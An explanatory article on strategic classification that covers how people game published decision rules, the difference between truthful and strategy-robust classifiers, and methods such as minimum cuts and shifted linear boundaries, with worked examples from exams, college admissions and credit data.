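# Manipulation-proof classifiers: what robustness to gaming can and cannot achieve in practice

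## How people game a classifier, and the standard model of it

A school that wants to admit the pupils most likely to do well could hand part of the job to a classifier, a procedure that turns measured facts about a person or item into a decision such as accept or reject. Each measured fact is called a feature, and the truth the classifier tries to predict, here whether the pupil will succeed, is called the label. The school uses the number of books in a pupil's home as a feature because it looks very promising. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, analysed surveys of more than 70,000 people in 27 nations and found that children from homes with many books got three more years of schooling than children from homes with none, whatever their parents' education, occupation and class.

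*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the problem in its modern form, points out that books are fairly cheap, so parents who know that the number of books matters can buy "an attic full of unread books" before the school decides. This raises the count without making their child any likelier to succeed, so the count becomes a much weaker predictor of who will do well.

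The original finding was sound for what it measured. Evans and colleagues used surveys that asked adults how many books their family had owned when they were 14, and nobody stood to gain from the answer. The number of books indicated a household where people read and talked about reading. In Australia, where the surveys also covered reading habits, only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. Because books are cheap, a home library reflects a family's tastes more than its income, which made the measure more useful to the researchers. But if an admissions office used it, families could easily afford to buy books just to improve an applicant's chances.

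Gaming a classifier means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the label. It need not involve lying or breaking a rule. If the change also makes the label better, it is improvement rather than gaming. In an example from the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a college applicant who switches schools to get a higher class rank is gaming, while one who spends more time studying is improving. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the decision rule.

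### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example from lending, in which a bank scores customers on their finances, the customers rearrange their finances to suit the score, and the score stops working.

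The law is a useful warning, but it isn't quantitative. How much a measure decays depends on how hard it is for people to change what it measures. A basketball coach who selects on height can tell everyone, because players can't make themselves taller. Hardt and colleagues take the law to suggest that a classifier loses all its accuracy once it is public, which can't be right in general.

The Lucas critique adds an explanation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the patterns in economic data come from people making the best decisions they can under the current policy. When the policy changes, the best decisions change, and so do the patterns. In his main example, sellers produce more only when prices are higher than they expected. Over a period of steady average inflation, an economist would find a stable trade-off between inflation and output.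 But if the government then raised inflation permanently, it would get no lasting extra output, because sellers would come to expect the higher rate.

More elaborate models of past data do not solve this problem. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that the models Lucas attacked were already dynamic, and that his complaint was that policy undermined the evidence behind them. Modeling the decision that people face does help. Lucas added that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides understand the policy in the same way, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence." Strategic classification starts from a similar assumption, that everyone can see the rule.

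### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe classification as a game in which the classifier's designer, called Jury, and the person being classified, called Contestant, move in a fixed order.

1. The designer publishes a rule $f$ and is bound by it. In the simplest version she knows how features and labels go together in the population, and what it costs people to change their features.
2. Each person, whose natural features are $x$, sees the rule and chooses which features $y$ to show. Moving from $x$ to $y$ has a manipulation cost, $c(x,y)$. Staying put is free.
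3. The designer applies the rule to the features that people show. Her score is the share of people for whom the decision matches the true label.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Commitment here means that the designer can announce a rule and keep to it, even when another rule would do better on the data that come in afterwards.

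A person's choice in the second step is simple to work out. If acceptance is worth $v$, the person compares $v$ with the cost of getting accepted. Somebody whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Somebody whom it would reject looks for the cheapest features that it would accept, and moves there if the cost is below $v$. The set of feature values that a person can move to for less than $v$ is that person's reach. The choice that serves the person best, given the rule and the costs, is the best response, written $\Delta_f(x)$:

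$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \big( v\cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(y)=\text{accept}\} - c(x,y) \big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the rule accepts $y$ and 0 if it does not. In a tie, the person stays put. (Hardt and colleagues code the two decisions as +1 and −1, which makes acceptance worth 2 in their formulas. Nothing hangs on the number.)

Write $h(x)$ for the true label of a person with natural features $x$, and $D$ for the distribution of people. The designer then wants the rule that solves

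$$\max_{f}\ \Pr_{x\sim D}\big( h(x) = f(\Delta_f(x)) \big)$$

Ordinary machine learning chooses $f$ to maximise the probability that $h(x) = f(x)$, assuming people's features stay fixed. The only change here is that $f$ is applied to the features people choose to show, which depend on $f$. The designer therefore has to account for people's responses while searching for the most accurate rule, not afterwards.

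### An exam with a cutoff

Suppose natural scores on an exam are spread evenly from 0 to 100. People with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified, so 40% of the population is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1. A crammer sells exam tricks that raise a score without teaching anything, at a price of 0.1 a point. Everyone's reach, the most points they would buy, is therefore 10, because 11 points would cost more than acceptance is worth.

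Without gaming, a cutoff of 60 would make no mistakes. Once the school publishes it, everyone with a natural score between 50 and 60 buys enough points to reach 60. (Someone at exactly 50 breaks even, but too few people have any one exact score for ties to matter.) Half the population now gets in, and a fifth of those admitted are unqualified.

The school can foresee this and set the cutoff at 70. A person then needs a natural score of at least 60 to reach it, so the school accepts exactly the qualified people, which no other cutoff would achieve.

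| Published cutoff | Natural scores that get in | Wrong decisions, as a share of everyone | Who pays for extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and up | 10%, all unqualified people who get in | 50 to 60, all unqualified |
| 65 | 55 and up | 5%, all unqualified people who get in | 55 to 65, half of them qualified |
| 70 | 60 and up | none | 60 to 70, all qualified |
| 75 | 65 and up | 5%, all qualified people who miss out | 65 to 75, all qualified |

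Each point the cutoff is above or below 70 adds one percentage point of errors. The last column shows that in every row a tenth of the population games the exam, at an average cost of 0.5 each, so the tougher cutoff doesn't reduce the total cost. It shifts that cost from unqualified people, who game their way past a cutoff of 60, to qualified people, who have to game the exam to reach 70 but would have passed at no cost if nobody could game it. For example, someone with a natural score of 62 incurs a cost of 0.8 to win a prize worth 1.

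The cutoff of 70 is a strategy-robust classifier, meaning one that is as accurate as possible after people have responded to it. People may still manipulate their features under such a classifier, unlike under a truthful classifier, where nobody gains by changing or hiding features.

The example also predicts what gaming should look like in the data. Under a cutoff of 70, nobody shows a score between 60 and 70, and a tenth of the population sits at exactly 70. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found a similar pattern in Colombia, where a poverty score decided who could get social benefits. When the government released the scoring formula to local officials, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This is good evidence that a known threshold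 attracts manipulation, but weaker evidence for the model's account of who manipulates and why. Camacho and Conover attribute the jump to corruption and tie it to local politics, and the model doesn't include officials who change other people's scores.

### What the model takes for granted

The exam example depends most on the assumption that the designer knows what manipulation costs. The standard model makes this assumption and also assumes that everyone faces the same costs; *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes both assumptions as typical of the literature. Researchers usually give the cost one of two forms. In one, it grows with the distance between the old features and the new. In the other, which they call separable, each set of features has its own cost and moving between two sets costs the difference, so going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever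 50 more books cost.

If the school has the costs wrong, its corrected cutoff will misclassify people. Suppose each point really costs 0.2, so that reach is 5. A cutoff of 70 then rejects qualified people with natural scores between 60 and 65, who make up 5% of the population. The naive cutoff of 60 would produce just as many errors. If reach varies from person to person, no single shift of the cutoff is right for everyone.

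There is some evidence that a classifier can work well despite moderate errors in its assumed costs. Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and assigned each of 15 features one of three cost weights by hand, acknowledging that their choices were rough. They then simulated spammers whose cost function differed somewhat from the one their method had used. Their classifier still beat a standard one that ignored gaming, even when the spammers could shift their features only a little. The experiment doesn't show how real spammers behave, because the simulated ones followed the best-response formula.

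The model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it rationally. Podimata calls full knowledge of the rule useful for working out the worst case but far from reality, since people adapt but seldom know exactly how the classifier works. They have to guess. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them, because they expect an AI to value that. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that gave no details of the task ahead. Those facing an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 on a seven-point scale) than those facing a human one (5.59).

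The same thing seems to happen when a real job is at stake. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on a freelancing site in two versions, and applicants who expected an AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical (4.41 against 4.02). They could not guarantee random assignment, so the controlled study is stronger evidence. These people changed their behaviour without having seen a rule, possibly in a direction that no classifier would have rewarded. A designer who computed their best response to the actual rule would have predicted different behaviour.

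A less obvious assumption of the standard model is that the designer moves once and everyone has adjusted by the time she measures her accuracy. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) drops that assumption and lets people adapt at their own pace. A designer who keeps retraining faster than people adapt ends up as the follower, which reverses the order of moves in the standard model. Retraining may settle at a fixed point, a rule that retraining on the behaviour it causes would leave unchanged. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the wider class of problems in which deploying a model changes the data, note that such a point can never be more accurate than the best rule the designer could have committed to at the start. The designer can't detect any shortfall from the data at a fixed point, because they come only from the rule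 already in use.

Finally, the model assumes that a person's true label stays fixed. In the designer's formula, that label is $h(x)$, which depends on the person's natural features, not the ones they end up showing. This assumption fits unread books and exam tricks, but not an applicant who raises a score from 62 to 70 by learning the material. That effort still counts as a manipulation cost in the model, although the school would presumably welcome it.

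## What it means for a classifier to be manipulation-proof

A "manipulation-proof" classifier can mean one that is truthful (nobody gains by manipulating), strategy-robust (accurate after manipulation) or a fixed point (stable under retraining). A classifier can have one of these properties and lack another, as the exam with a cutoff shows.

### The exam again

In that example, people with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and points cost 0.1 each. The strategy-robust cutoff of 70 is not truthful, since everyone with a natural score between 60 and 70 gains by buying points. The school relies on them to do so, because it would reject them all if they kept their natural scores.

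A fixed point can be less accurate than the cutoff of 70. Suppose the school sets the cutoff at 67 and later learns who was qualified. Everyone with a natural score between 57 and 67 has shown exactly 67, and seven in ten of them are qualified, so the school does best by still accepting 67. Unqualified people who got in make up 3% of the population, but no other cutoff does better on these data. The school therefore has no reason to change the cutoff when it retrains, even though moving it to 70 would eliminate the errors.

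For a truthful rule, write $p(s)$ for the chance of acceptance at a shown score of $s$. Someone at $s$ who buys $t$ points gains $p(s+t)-p(s)$ and pays $0.1t$. Nobody gains by buying if, for every $s$ and every $t>0$,

$$p(s+t)-p(s)\le 0.1\,t$$

The chance of acceptance can rise by at most 0.1 per point. Any ordinary cutoff violates this limit, because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a single score. Without randomizing, the school could only accept everyone, which is wrong for 60% of people, or reject everyone, which is wrong for 40%.

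A truthful rule can do much better if it randomizes. One such rule raises the probability of acceptance steadily from 0 at a score of 55 to 1 at 65. Unqualified people between 55 and 60 make up 5% of the population and are accepted a quarter of the time on average, which produces errors for 1.25% of the population. Qualified people between 60 and 65 are rejected equally often, which adds another 1.25%, for a total of 2.5%. No truthful rule has a lower error rate. If $q$ is the probability of acceptance at 60, the limit on the slope forces errors of at least $5q^2+5(1-q)^2$ percent, which is smallest, at 2.5, when $q$ is one half.

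The truthful rule is thus 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but it avoids the crammer's fees, which average 0.05 per member of the population under the cutoff of 70. It also depends less on people doing what the model predicts. The next table shows the share of wrong decisions under each rule when the school's assumptions fail.

| What actually happens | Cutoff of 70 | Chance rising from 55 to 65 |
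|---|---|---|
| Points cost 0.1, everyone responds | 0% | 2.5% |
| Nobody buys points | 10% | 2.5% |
| Points cost 0.2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Points cost 0.05 | 10% | 15% |

The truthful rule is more accurate than the cutoff if more than a quarter of the people between 60 and 70 fail to buy the points they need. But if points cost less than the school thought, the rule stops being truthful and does worse than the cutoff. At 0.05 a point, it is worthwhile for everyone with a natural score above 45 to buy enough points to reach 65, where acceptance is certain.

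### The revelation principle

The exam poses a problem for the revelation principle, a famous result in economics. The principle holds that a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, because for any rule there is a truthful one that gives every person the same decision. To construct it, the designer works out what decision each person would get by manipulating the original rule as well as possible, then gives them that decision directly.

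Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, give a short proof for the case where every misreport is either free or impossible. Write $x\to x'$ if a person with features $x$ can pass as one with features $x'$ (everyone can pass as themselves). Replace the old rule $f$ with

$$f'(x)=\max_{x'\,:\,x\to x'} f(x')$$

where 1 stands for acceptance and 0 for rejection. By construction $f'$ gives everyone the decision they would have obtained by gaming $f$. It remains to show that nobody wants to game $f'$. Suppose Ann can pass as Bob. If misreports are transitive, meaning that whenever A can pass as B and B as C, A can also pass as C, then Ann can pass as anyone Bob can pass as. Her best result under the old rule was therefore at least as good as his, and under the new rule she gains nothing by posing as him.

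Without transitivity the argument breaks down. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, illustrate this with three types of people, each able to look a little better than they are but not much better. Exam scores of 55, 62 and 71 fit their description:

- The person at 55 can reach 62 for 0.7.
- The person at 62 can reach 71 for 0.9.
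- The person at 55 would have to pay 1.6 to reach 71, more than acceptance is worth.

The school wants to accept the people at 62 and 71 and reject the one at 55. It can do this by accepting only people who show a 71, since the person at 62 will buy the extra points and the person at 55 won't. No truthful rule can produce the same decisions, because it would have to accept anyone who shows a 62, and then the person at 55 would show a 62 as well.

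Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Kephart and Conitzer (2016) that the revelation principle holds in their setting, where each misreport is either free or impossible, if and only if misreports are transitive. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) similarly finds that when classifiers are learned from data, transitivity lets a designer restrict the search to truthful classifiers without loss. Small exaggerations usually aren't transitive, because a person who can exaggerate by ten points can't necessarily exaggerate by twenty.

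### Why the best rule can be hard to find

When the revelation principle fails, the best rule may require some people to misreport, so the designer can't limit her search to truthful rules. She has to work out who would pose as whom under each rule she considers. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard: a fast method for solving every instance would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is NP-hard even if the only decisions are accept and reject and everyone wants to be accepted.

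Their proof constructs a difficult population, which can be illustrated with school admissions. A school teaches many subjects. Each subject has good applicants, whom the school must not reject and who can show either of two certificates. Bad applicants can pass as good ones in any subject if the school doesn't ask for a certificate. Each bad applicant can also show a few of the certificates, but not all of them. The school therefore has to demand certificates, and it must accept at least one of the two in every subject while admitting as few bad applicants as possible. With 50 subjects, there are about a quadrillion ways to pick one certificate from each pair, and finding the best selection is the MinSAT problem, which is known to be hard.

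Certificates are useful only because transitivity fails. A bad applicant can pass as a good one, and the good one can show either certificate, but the bad applicant can't show both.

This result applies to the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The exam also violates transitivity, but its best cutoff can be found with one line of arithmetic because scores lie on a single scale and everyone can change their score by up to the same amount.

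A manipulation-proof classifier can be harder to find when people want different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues show that even where the revelation principle holds, finding the best truthful rule that doesn't use chance is NP-hard once there are three possible outcomes and people rank them differently. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) give an example of differing preferences from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when rules decided who got a virus test. People who could easily work from home wanted to know whether they were infected, while people who would lose their income in quarantine preferred not to take the test.

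### Applicants who withhold test scores

When people can hide features but not forge them, a designer can insist on truthfulness without losing accuracy compared with the best rule that people would game. The revelation principle holds in this case because hiding is transitive, meaning that someone who can drop one score and then another can drop both at once.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues take their main example from American college admissions. Most colleges require a score from at least one of two standard tests, the SAT and the ACT. Applicants who have taken both may send only the better score, and the college can't tell them from someone who took only one test. This problem arises only because some applicants really do have just one score. If everybody took both tests, the college could reject anyone who left one out.

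Applicants do seem to behave this way. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) analysed applications to 50 major US colleges for entry in fall 2021, when the pandemic had led many colleges to make scores optional. Applicants disclosed high scores and withheld low ones, and their choices also depended on the college's selectivity, its statements about testing, and how hard it had been for their local peers to take a test. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported College Board data on the same admissions round, in which enrolled students who had sent scores matched the median of their college's earlier classes, while those who had withheld them averaged the 19th percentile. The colleges had published no exact rule, so applicants had to guess what would help, but it is fairly easy to guess that withholding a low score would.

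Krishnaswamy and colleagues simplify each score to high or low, which gives eight kinds of applicant, and assume that each kind makes up an eighth of the population. The table below adds the decisions under three scenarios and the resulting errors.

| SAT, ACT | Share qualified | Obvious rule, nobody withholds | Obvious rule, people withhold | Best truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 90% | accept | accept | accept |
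| high, low | 70% | accept | accept | accept |
| low, high | 30% | reject | accept | reject |
| low, low | 10% | reject | reject | reject |
| high, none | 60% | accept | accept | accept |
| none, high | 60% | accept | accept | reject |
| low, none | 20% | reject | reject | reject |
| none, low | 20% | reject | reject | reject |
| **Wrong decisions** | | **25%** | **30%** | **27.5%** |

The obvious rule accepts applicants from any group in which more than half are qualified. It misclassifies 25% of applicants even if nobody withholds a score, because the scores are imperfect predictors. Once applicants know the rule, those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score hide the SAT score and get in. Only 30% of them are qualified, so the overall error rate rises to 30%.

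The college can stop this by rejecting everyone who shows only a high ACT score. This wrongly rejects most applicants who really took only the ACT, but it lowers the error rate to 27.5%, the lowest any rule can achieve here. The college still accepts applicants who show only a high SAT score, because the people who could imitate them, those with a high SAT score and some ACT score, are people it wants anyway.

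The college's best policy depends on how many applicants have something to hide. In the table, half of them took both tests. *College Entrance Exam-Taking Strategies in Georgia* (2021) found that one-third of exam takers in that state did. If the share in the table were a third and the success rates stayed the same, admitting the hiders and rejecting the honest ACT-takers would be equally harmful, at 3.3 percentage points each. If fewer than a third took both tests, the college would do better to accept a high ACT score from anyone, even though it would admit some unqualified applicants.

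Withholding a score is free, so no manipulation cost deters applicants. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) lists withheld features among the settings where the designer has to provide the incentive for honesty. Its solution has some users make payments, which few colleges would want to copy. Krishnaswamy and colleagues provide the incentive without payments.

### Finding the best truthful rule with a minimum cut

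With eight kinds of applicant, one could try all 256 rules. For larger problems, Krishnaswamy and colleagues convert the search into a network problem that existing algorithms can solve quickly. The network has one node for each kind of applicant, plus a source and a sink, with one-way links between nodes.

1. A pipe runs from the source to each kind $x$. Its capacity is the share of the population that is of kind $x$ and unqualified.
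2. A pipe runs from each kind $x$ to the sink. Its capacity is the share of the population that is of kind $x$ and qualified.
3. Wherever $x$ can pass as $x'$, a pipe of infinite capacity runs from $x$ to $x'$.

A cut divides the nodes into a source side and a sink side. Its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes leading from the source side to the sink side. The college accepts the kinds on the sink side and rejects the others.

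Accepting a kind cuts its pipe from the source, whose capacity is the fraction of the population that is of that kind and unqualified. Rejecting a kind cuts its pipe to the sink, whose capacity is the fraction that is of that kind and qualified. The total capacity of these cut pipes is therefore the error rate. Any cut that rejects $x$ but accepts something $x$ could pass as would also sever a pipe of infinite capacity, so only truthful rules remain.

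In the SAT and ACT example, the choice comes down to two groups: people with a low SAT and a high ACT score, and people with only a high ACT score. Rejecting the first group misclassifies 3.75% of the population, and accepting it misclassifies 8.75%. Rejecting the second group misclassifies 7.5%, and accepting it misclassifies 5%. Rejecting the first group and accepting the second would produce the fewest errors, 8.75% in total, but an infinite pipe rules out that combination. Accepting both groups misclassifies 13.75% and rejecting both misclassifies 11.25%, so the minimum cut rejects both.

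The running time grows only polynomially with the number of kinds, and Zhang and colleagues extend the method to more than two outcomes. They also prove that when there are two outcomes and every misreport is either free or impossible, some deterministic rule does as well as any truthful randomized rule. Randomizing helped in the exam because points cost money.

The method needs to know how common each kind of applicant is and how many of them are qualified, but a designer has only a sample. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe a case with two features that can each take any value between 0 and 1. Almost no new applicant with both features will match anyone in the sample, so the rule has no data on them and rejects them all. Truthfulness can limit this kind of overfitting, and Zhang and Conitzer derive a bound on the data needed that does not depend on which family of classifiers the designer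 searches. But truthfulness isn't enough to prevent overfitting when the minimum cut is used on continuous features.

### What every truthful rule looks like

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also characterise all truthful rules, meaning those that remove the incentive to withhold features. They prove that a rule is truthful exactly when it can be written as a collection of simple classifiers that accepts a person if at least one classifier does. Each simple classifier uses only a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them.

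A rule that gives each person the best result from the classifiers they qualify for is truthful, because hiding a feature can only disqualify them from some of the classifiers and never changes the results of the rest. Conversely, any truthful rule can be written this way, with one part for each combination of features that people might have. By hiding features, a person can reach any part that requires only some of the features they have. Since the rule is truthful, revealing everything already gives them the best result among the parts they qualify for.

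The theorem gives a simpler description of the college's solution than the minimum cut did. The best truthful rule in the table needs just one classifier, which requires an SAT score, accepts if it is high, and ignores the ACT. If the college added a second classifier that accepts any high ACT score, the rule would still be truthful, but the people who previously got in by hiding their SAT scores would now get in without hiding them, and the error rate would be 30%.

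Two practical methods come out of this. The first, hill-climbing, picks some sets of features and trains a classifier for each in turn, using only the people whom all the others reject. The number of errors on the training data can't rise at any step, so the process settles, usually within five passes. The second modifies logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and accepts if the total is high enough. It counts a missing feature as zero and forbids negative weights, so leaving something out never raises the total. A feature that counts against people, such as missed payments, has to be reversed, for example by using ten minus the number missed, so that someone who leaves it blank scores no better than someone who missed ten.

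Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would be right half the time, deleted 20% of the feature values at random to imitate natural gaps, and computed which features each applicant would hide. The table compares their version of logistic regression with an ordinary one that fills gaps with the average or most common value. Both used all available features, with numerical ones sorted into bins.

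| Accuracy | Ordinary, nobody withholds | Ordinary, people withhold | Truthful, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Requiring truthfulness lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, while withholding made the ordinary method no better than guessing in Poland and Taiwan. The loss was larger in Poland with only four features and no bins, where hill-climbing reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary method when nobody withheld anything.

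The choice of truthful method also mattered a lot. The minimum cut did no better than chance on the full set of unbinned features in any of the four countries. The truthful logistic regression scored 49.9% on four unbinned features from Taiwan and 64.6% after binning.

Sometimes the ordinary method was safe only by luck. With four unbinned features, it scored 79.1% in Australia despite withholding, almost the same as hill-climbing at 79.2%. The values it filled in for missing features counted against applicants, so they had little reason to withhold information. A lender could check for this before adopting a more elaborate method.

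The applicants in these tests hid features perfectly and effortlessly, which real borrowers wouldn't manage, so the tests probably exaggerate the ordinary method's collapse. The figures for truthful applicants don't depend on how well people hide features, but they do assume that gaps in the data fall at random, and real ones often don't. Recent immigrants, for example, may have no credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues accept that their methods may hurt people with more missing data and regard this as partly unavoidable, since anyone can imitate a person who lacks a feature.

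### How adversarial robustness differs

Adversarial robustness is a similar-sounding term in machine learning, but it assumes a much more hostile opponent. The standard example is an attacker who adds a little noise to a photograph of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon. The attacker gains from any error and can change the input freely up to a set distance, but no further.

Sundaram and colleagues fit both problems into one model by giving each person a number for how strongly they prefer acceptance. If everyone has the same positive number, the model becomes the game that Hardt and colleagues studied. It becomes an adversarial attack if unqualified people want acceptance, qualified people want rejection, and everyone can change their features without penalty up to a limit.

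On the exam, this would mean that everyone can freely shift their score by up to ten points in either direction, and that qualified people use this to fail. Someone at 45 and someone at 65 can then both get a 55, and whether the school accepts or rejects that score, it gets one of them wrong. The same goes for every pair of people 20 points apart on either side of 60, so no rule can have an error rate below 20%. The cutoff of 70 had no errors against ordinary applicants, who all want to get in, because the qualified ones raised their scores, as the school wanted.

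Training a classifier to resist an adversary who isn't there substantially lowers its accuracy. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A classifier trained in the normal way labelled 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. One trained to withstand adversarial attacks labelled 79.8% of the same pictures correctly, and 45.5% under attack. This second classifier averaged 69.9% against milder opponents, who gain from just one particular wrong label for each category.

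Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training a classifier against only those attacks that an opponent might want to make. The designer lists the incentives she considers possible. A short list preserves more accuracy on unaltered inputs but leaves the classifier vulnerable if the true incentive isn't on it, and a list of every possible incentive is equivalent to full adversarial training. In their experiments, classifiers trained this way did much better against opponents with their own goals than adversarially trained classifiers did, and the damage from a wrong list was usually manageable. Even rough knowledge of opponents' incentives can shorten the list. Sellers on an online marketplace, for instance, want their products to look better than they are, so the designer needn't defend against changes that make a product look worse.

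## When gaming can be cancelled out, and when errors must remain

In the exam, raising the cutoff to 70 cancelled out the gaming completely. Whether a designer can do this elsewhere depends on which feature values unqualified people can reach.

A person with natural features $x$ can reach a set of values $R(x)$, which includes $x$ itself, and the rule accepts a set of values $A$. The person gets in if and only if $R(x)$ contains at least one value in $A$. A rule is therefore perfectly accurate after gaming if no unqualified person can reach any value in $A$ and every qualified person can reach at least one.

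Let $U$ be the set of all values that at least one unqualified person can reach. To keep unqualified people out, the designer has to reject everything in $U$. She loses nothing by accepting everything else, because extra accepted values can only help qualified people. So a perfect rule exists if and only if

$$R(x)\not\subseteq U\quad\text{for every qualified } x$$

A classifier can avoid all errors only if each qualified person can reach some value that no unqualified person can. If a qualified person can't, then whatever value they show, some unqualified person could show it too. The designer then has to reject the qualified person or accept at least one unqualified person, and more data or computing power can't change that.

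### A wide income band and a narrow one

Suppose a city offers cheap flats to households that earn between 40,000 and 70,000 a year. Any household can raise or lower its income by up to 10,000, by working overtime or postponing a bonus, before the trouble outweighs the benefit of the flat. Households below the band can reach almost 50,000, and households above it can get down to just over 60,000. The city makes no mistakes if it accepts only incomes between 50,000 and 60,000, because every qualified household can show an income in that range and no unqualified household can.

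Now suppose the band runs only from 40,000 to 55,000. Households just below it can still reach almost 50,000, and those just above it can get down to about 45,000, so unqualified households can reach every income in the band. The city does best by accepting a single income, such as 47,500. Everyone who naturally earns between 37,500 and 57,500 gets a flat. If households are spread evenly over these incomes, a quarter of those admitted are unqualified.

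If the band is even narrower, less than 10,000 wide, the city would make fewer errors by rejecting everyone. Accepting even one income admits every household within 10,000 of it, a range 20,000 wide, and most of those households would be unqualified.

### Small groups and sharp corners

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, analyse this obstacle for any number of features. If cost is proportional to distance, each accepted point lets in everyone within a fixed distance of it, the reach. The group that gets in is therefore made up of overlapping balls of that radius (circles, with two features). It can't be smaller than one ball, taper to a thin strip or have a sharp outward corner. An outward bend of radius $r$ in the published boundary becomes a gentler bend, of radius $r$ plus the reach, in the boundary between those who get in and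 those who don't.

Corners matter because ordinary rules have them. Suppose a school wants pupils whose natural scores are at least 60 in both maths and English. Acceptance is worth 1 and each point added in either subject costs 0.1, so a pupil will add at most 10 points in total. To keep out everyone who falls short in only one subject, the school has to require 70 in both. A qualified pupil with 62 and 85 can meet this requirement by adding 8 points, but one with 62 in both would need to add 16. No rule can admit this second pupil without also admitting somebody unqualified. The problem would disappear if the 10-point limit applied to each subject separately.

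This limit also applies to more flexible models. A large enough neural network can normally approximate any boundary, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that this is no longer true once people respond to the classifier. For some populations that could be classified perfectly without gaming, no classifier does better after gaming than always guessing the more common label. In one dimension, this happens if every qualified person has a very close unqualified neighbour on each side. In another of their constructions, the best accuracy approaches 50% as reach grows.

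These populations are worst cases. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also simulated two overlapping groups that an unrestricted classifier could label perfectly if nobody gamed it. The best accuracy after gaming fell as overlap and reach grew. However, where the overlap was large, this accuracy was still well above what a linear classifier could achieve, so a curved boundary can be worth having even though gaming distorts it.

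### Shifting a straight boundary

Linear classifiers don't have the problem with corners. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and accepts a person if the weighted total $w\cdot x$ is at least a threshold $b$. With two features, its boundary is a straight line.

Suppose that every unit of distance costs $c$, in any direction and for everyone, and that acceptance is worth $v$. A person will then travel at most $v/c$. The total rises fastest if they head straight for the boundary, in which case it goes up by $\|w\|$ per unit of distance, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. So nobody can raise their total by more than $(v/c)\|w\|$, and everyone can raise it by that much. The designer can cancel this out by publishing the rule

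$$w\cdot x\;\ge\; b+\frac{v}{c}\,\|w\|$$

People then get in if and only if their natural total is at least $b$. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove a lemma to this effect in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, which also covers other ways of measuring distance. If the original rule classifies everyone correctly on their natural features, the shifted rule classifies everyone correctly after gaming. They credit the adjustment to a 2021 paper by Saba Ahmadi and colleagues.

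The shift reproduces the original rule's decisions, so it is useful even if that rule makes mistakes. If everyone has the same reach and the designer knows what it is, gaming does not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy.

The number of qualified people who have to game the shifted rule to be accepted depends on the margin, which is the distance from the original boundary to the nearest person. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with six people on a plane and a reach of 0.5. Four qualified people are at height 1 and two unqualified people are at height −1. A horizontal boundary at height 0 has a margin of 1. After it moves up to 0.5, all the qualified people are still above it, so nobody has a reason to change their features. A sloping boundary can also separate the two groups, but one qualified person is only about 0.45 beyond it. After that boundary moves by 0.5, this person has to game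 the rule to be accepted.

If the margin is at least as large as the reach, the shifted rule is truthful and perfectly accurate. That condition requires a gap between the two groups of at least twice the reach, because the margin measures the distance on only one side of the boundary. But a smaller gap, equal to the reach, is enough if the designer puts the published boundary exactly at the limit of what unqualified people can reach.

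Finding a boundary with a wide margin is harder if the designer sees only the features that people choose to show, because everyone who games the rule ends up exactly on the published boundary. Shen and colleagues study a setting where people arrive one at a time and the designer learns each person's label after the decision. When someone on the boundary turns out to be unqualified, their method moves that data point back by the full reach, then fits the widest-margin boundary to the corrected data. They prove that if the groups are separable, the method makes only finitely many mistakes. With a wide enough margin, people also stop gaming after finitely many attempts, whereas under an earlier method, the strategic perceptron, they can keep gaming forever.

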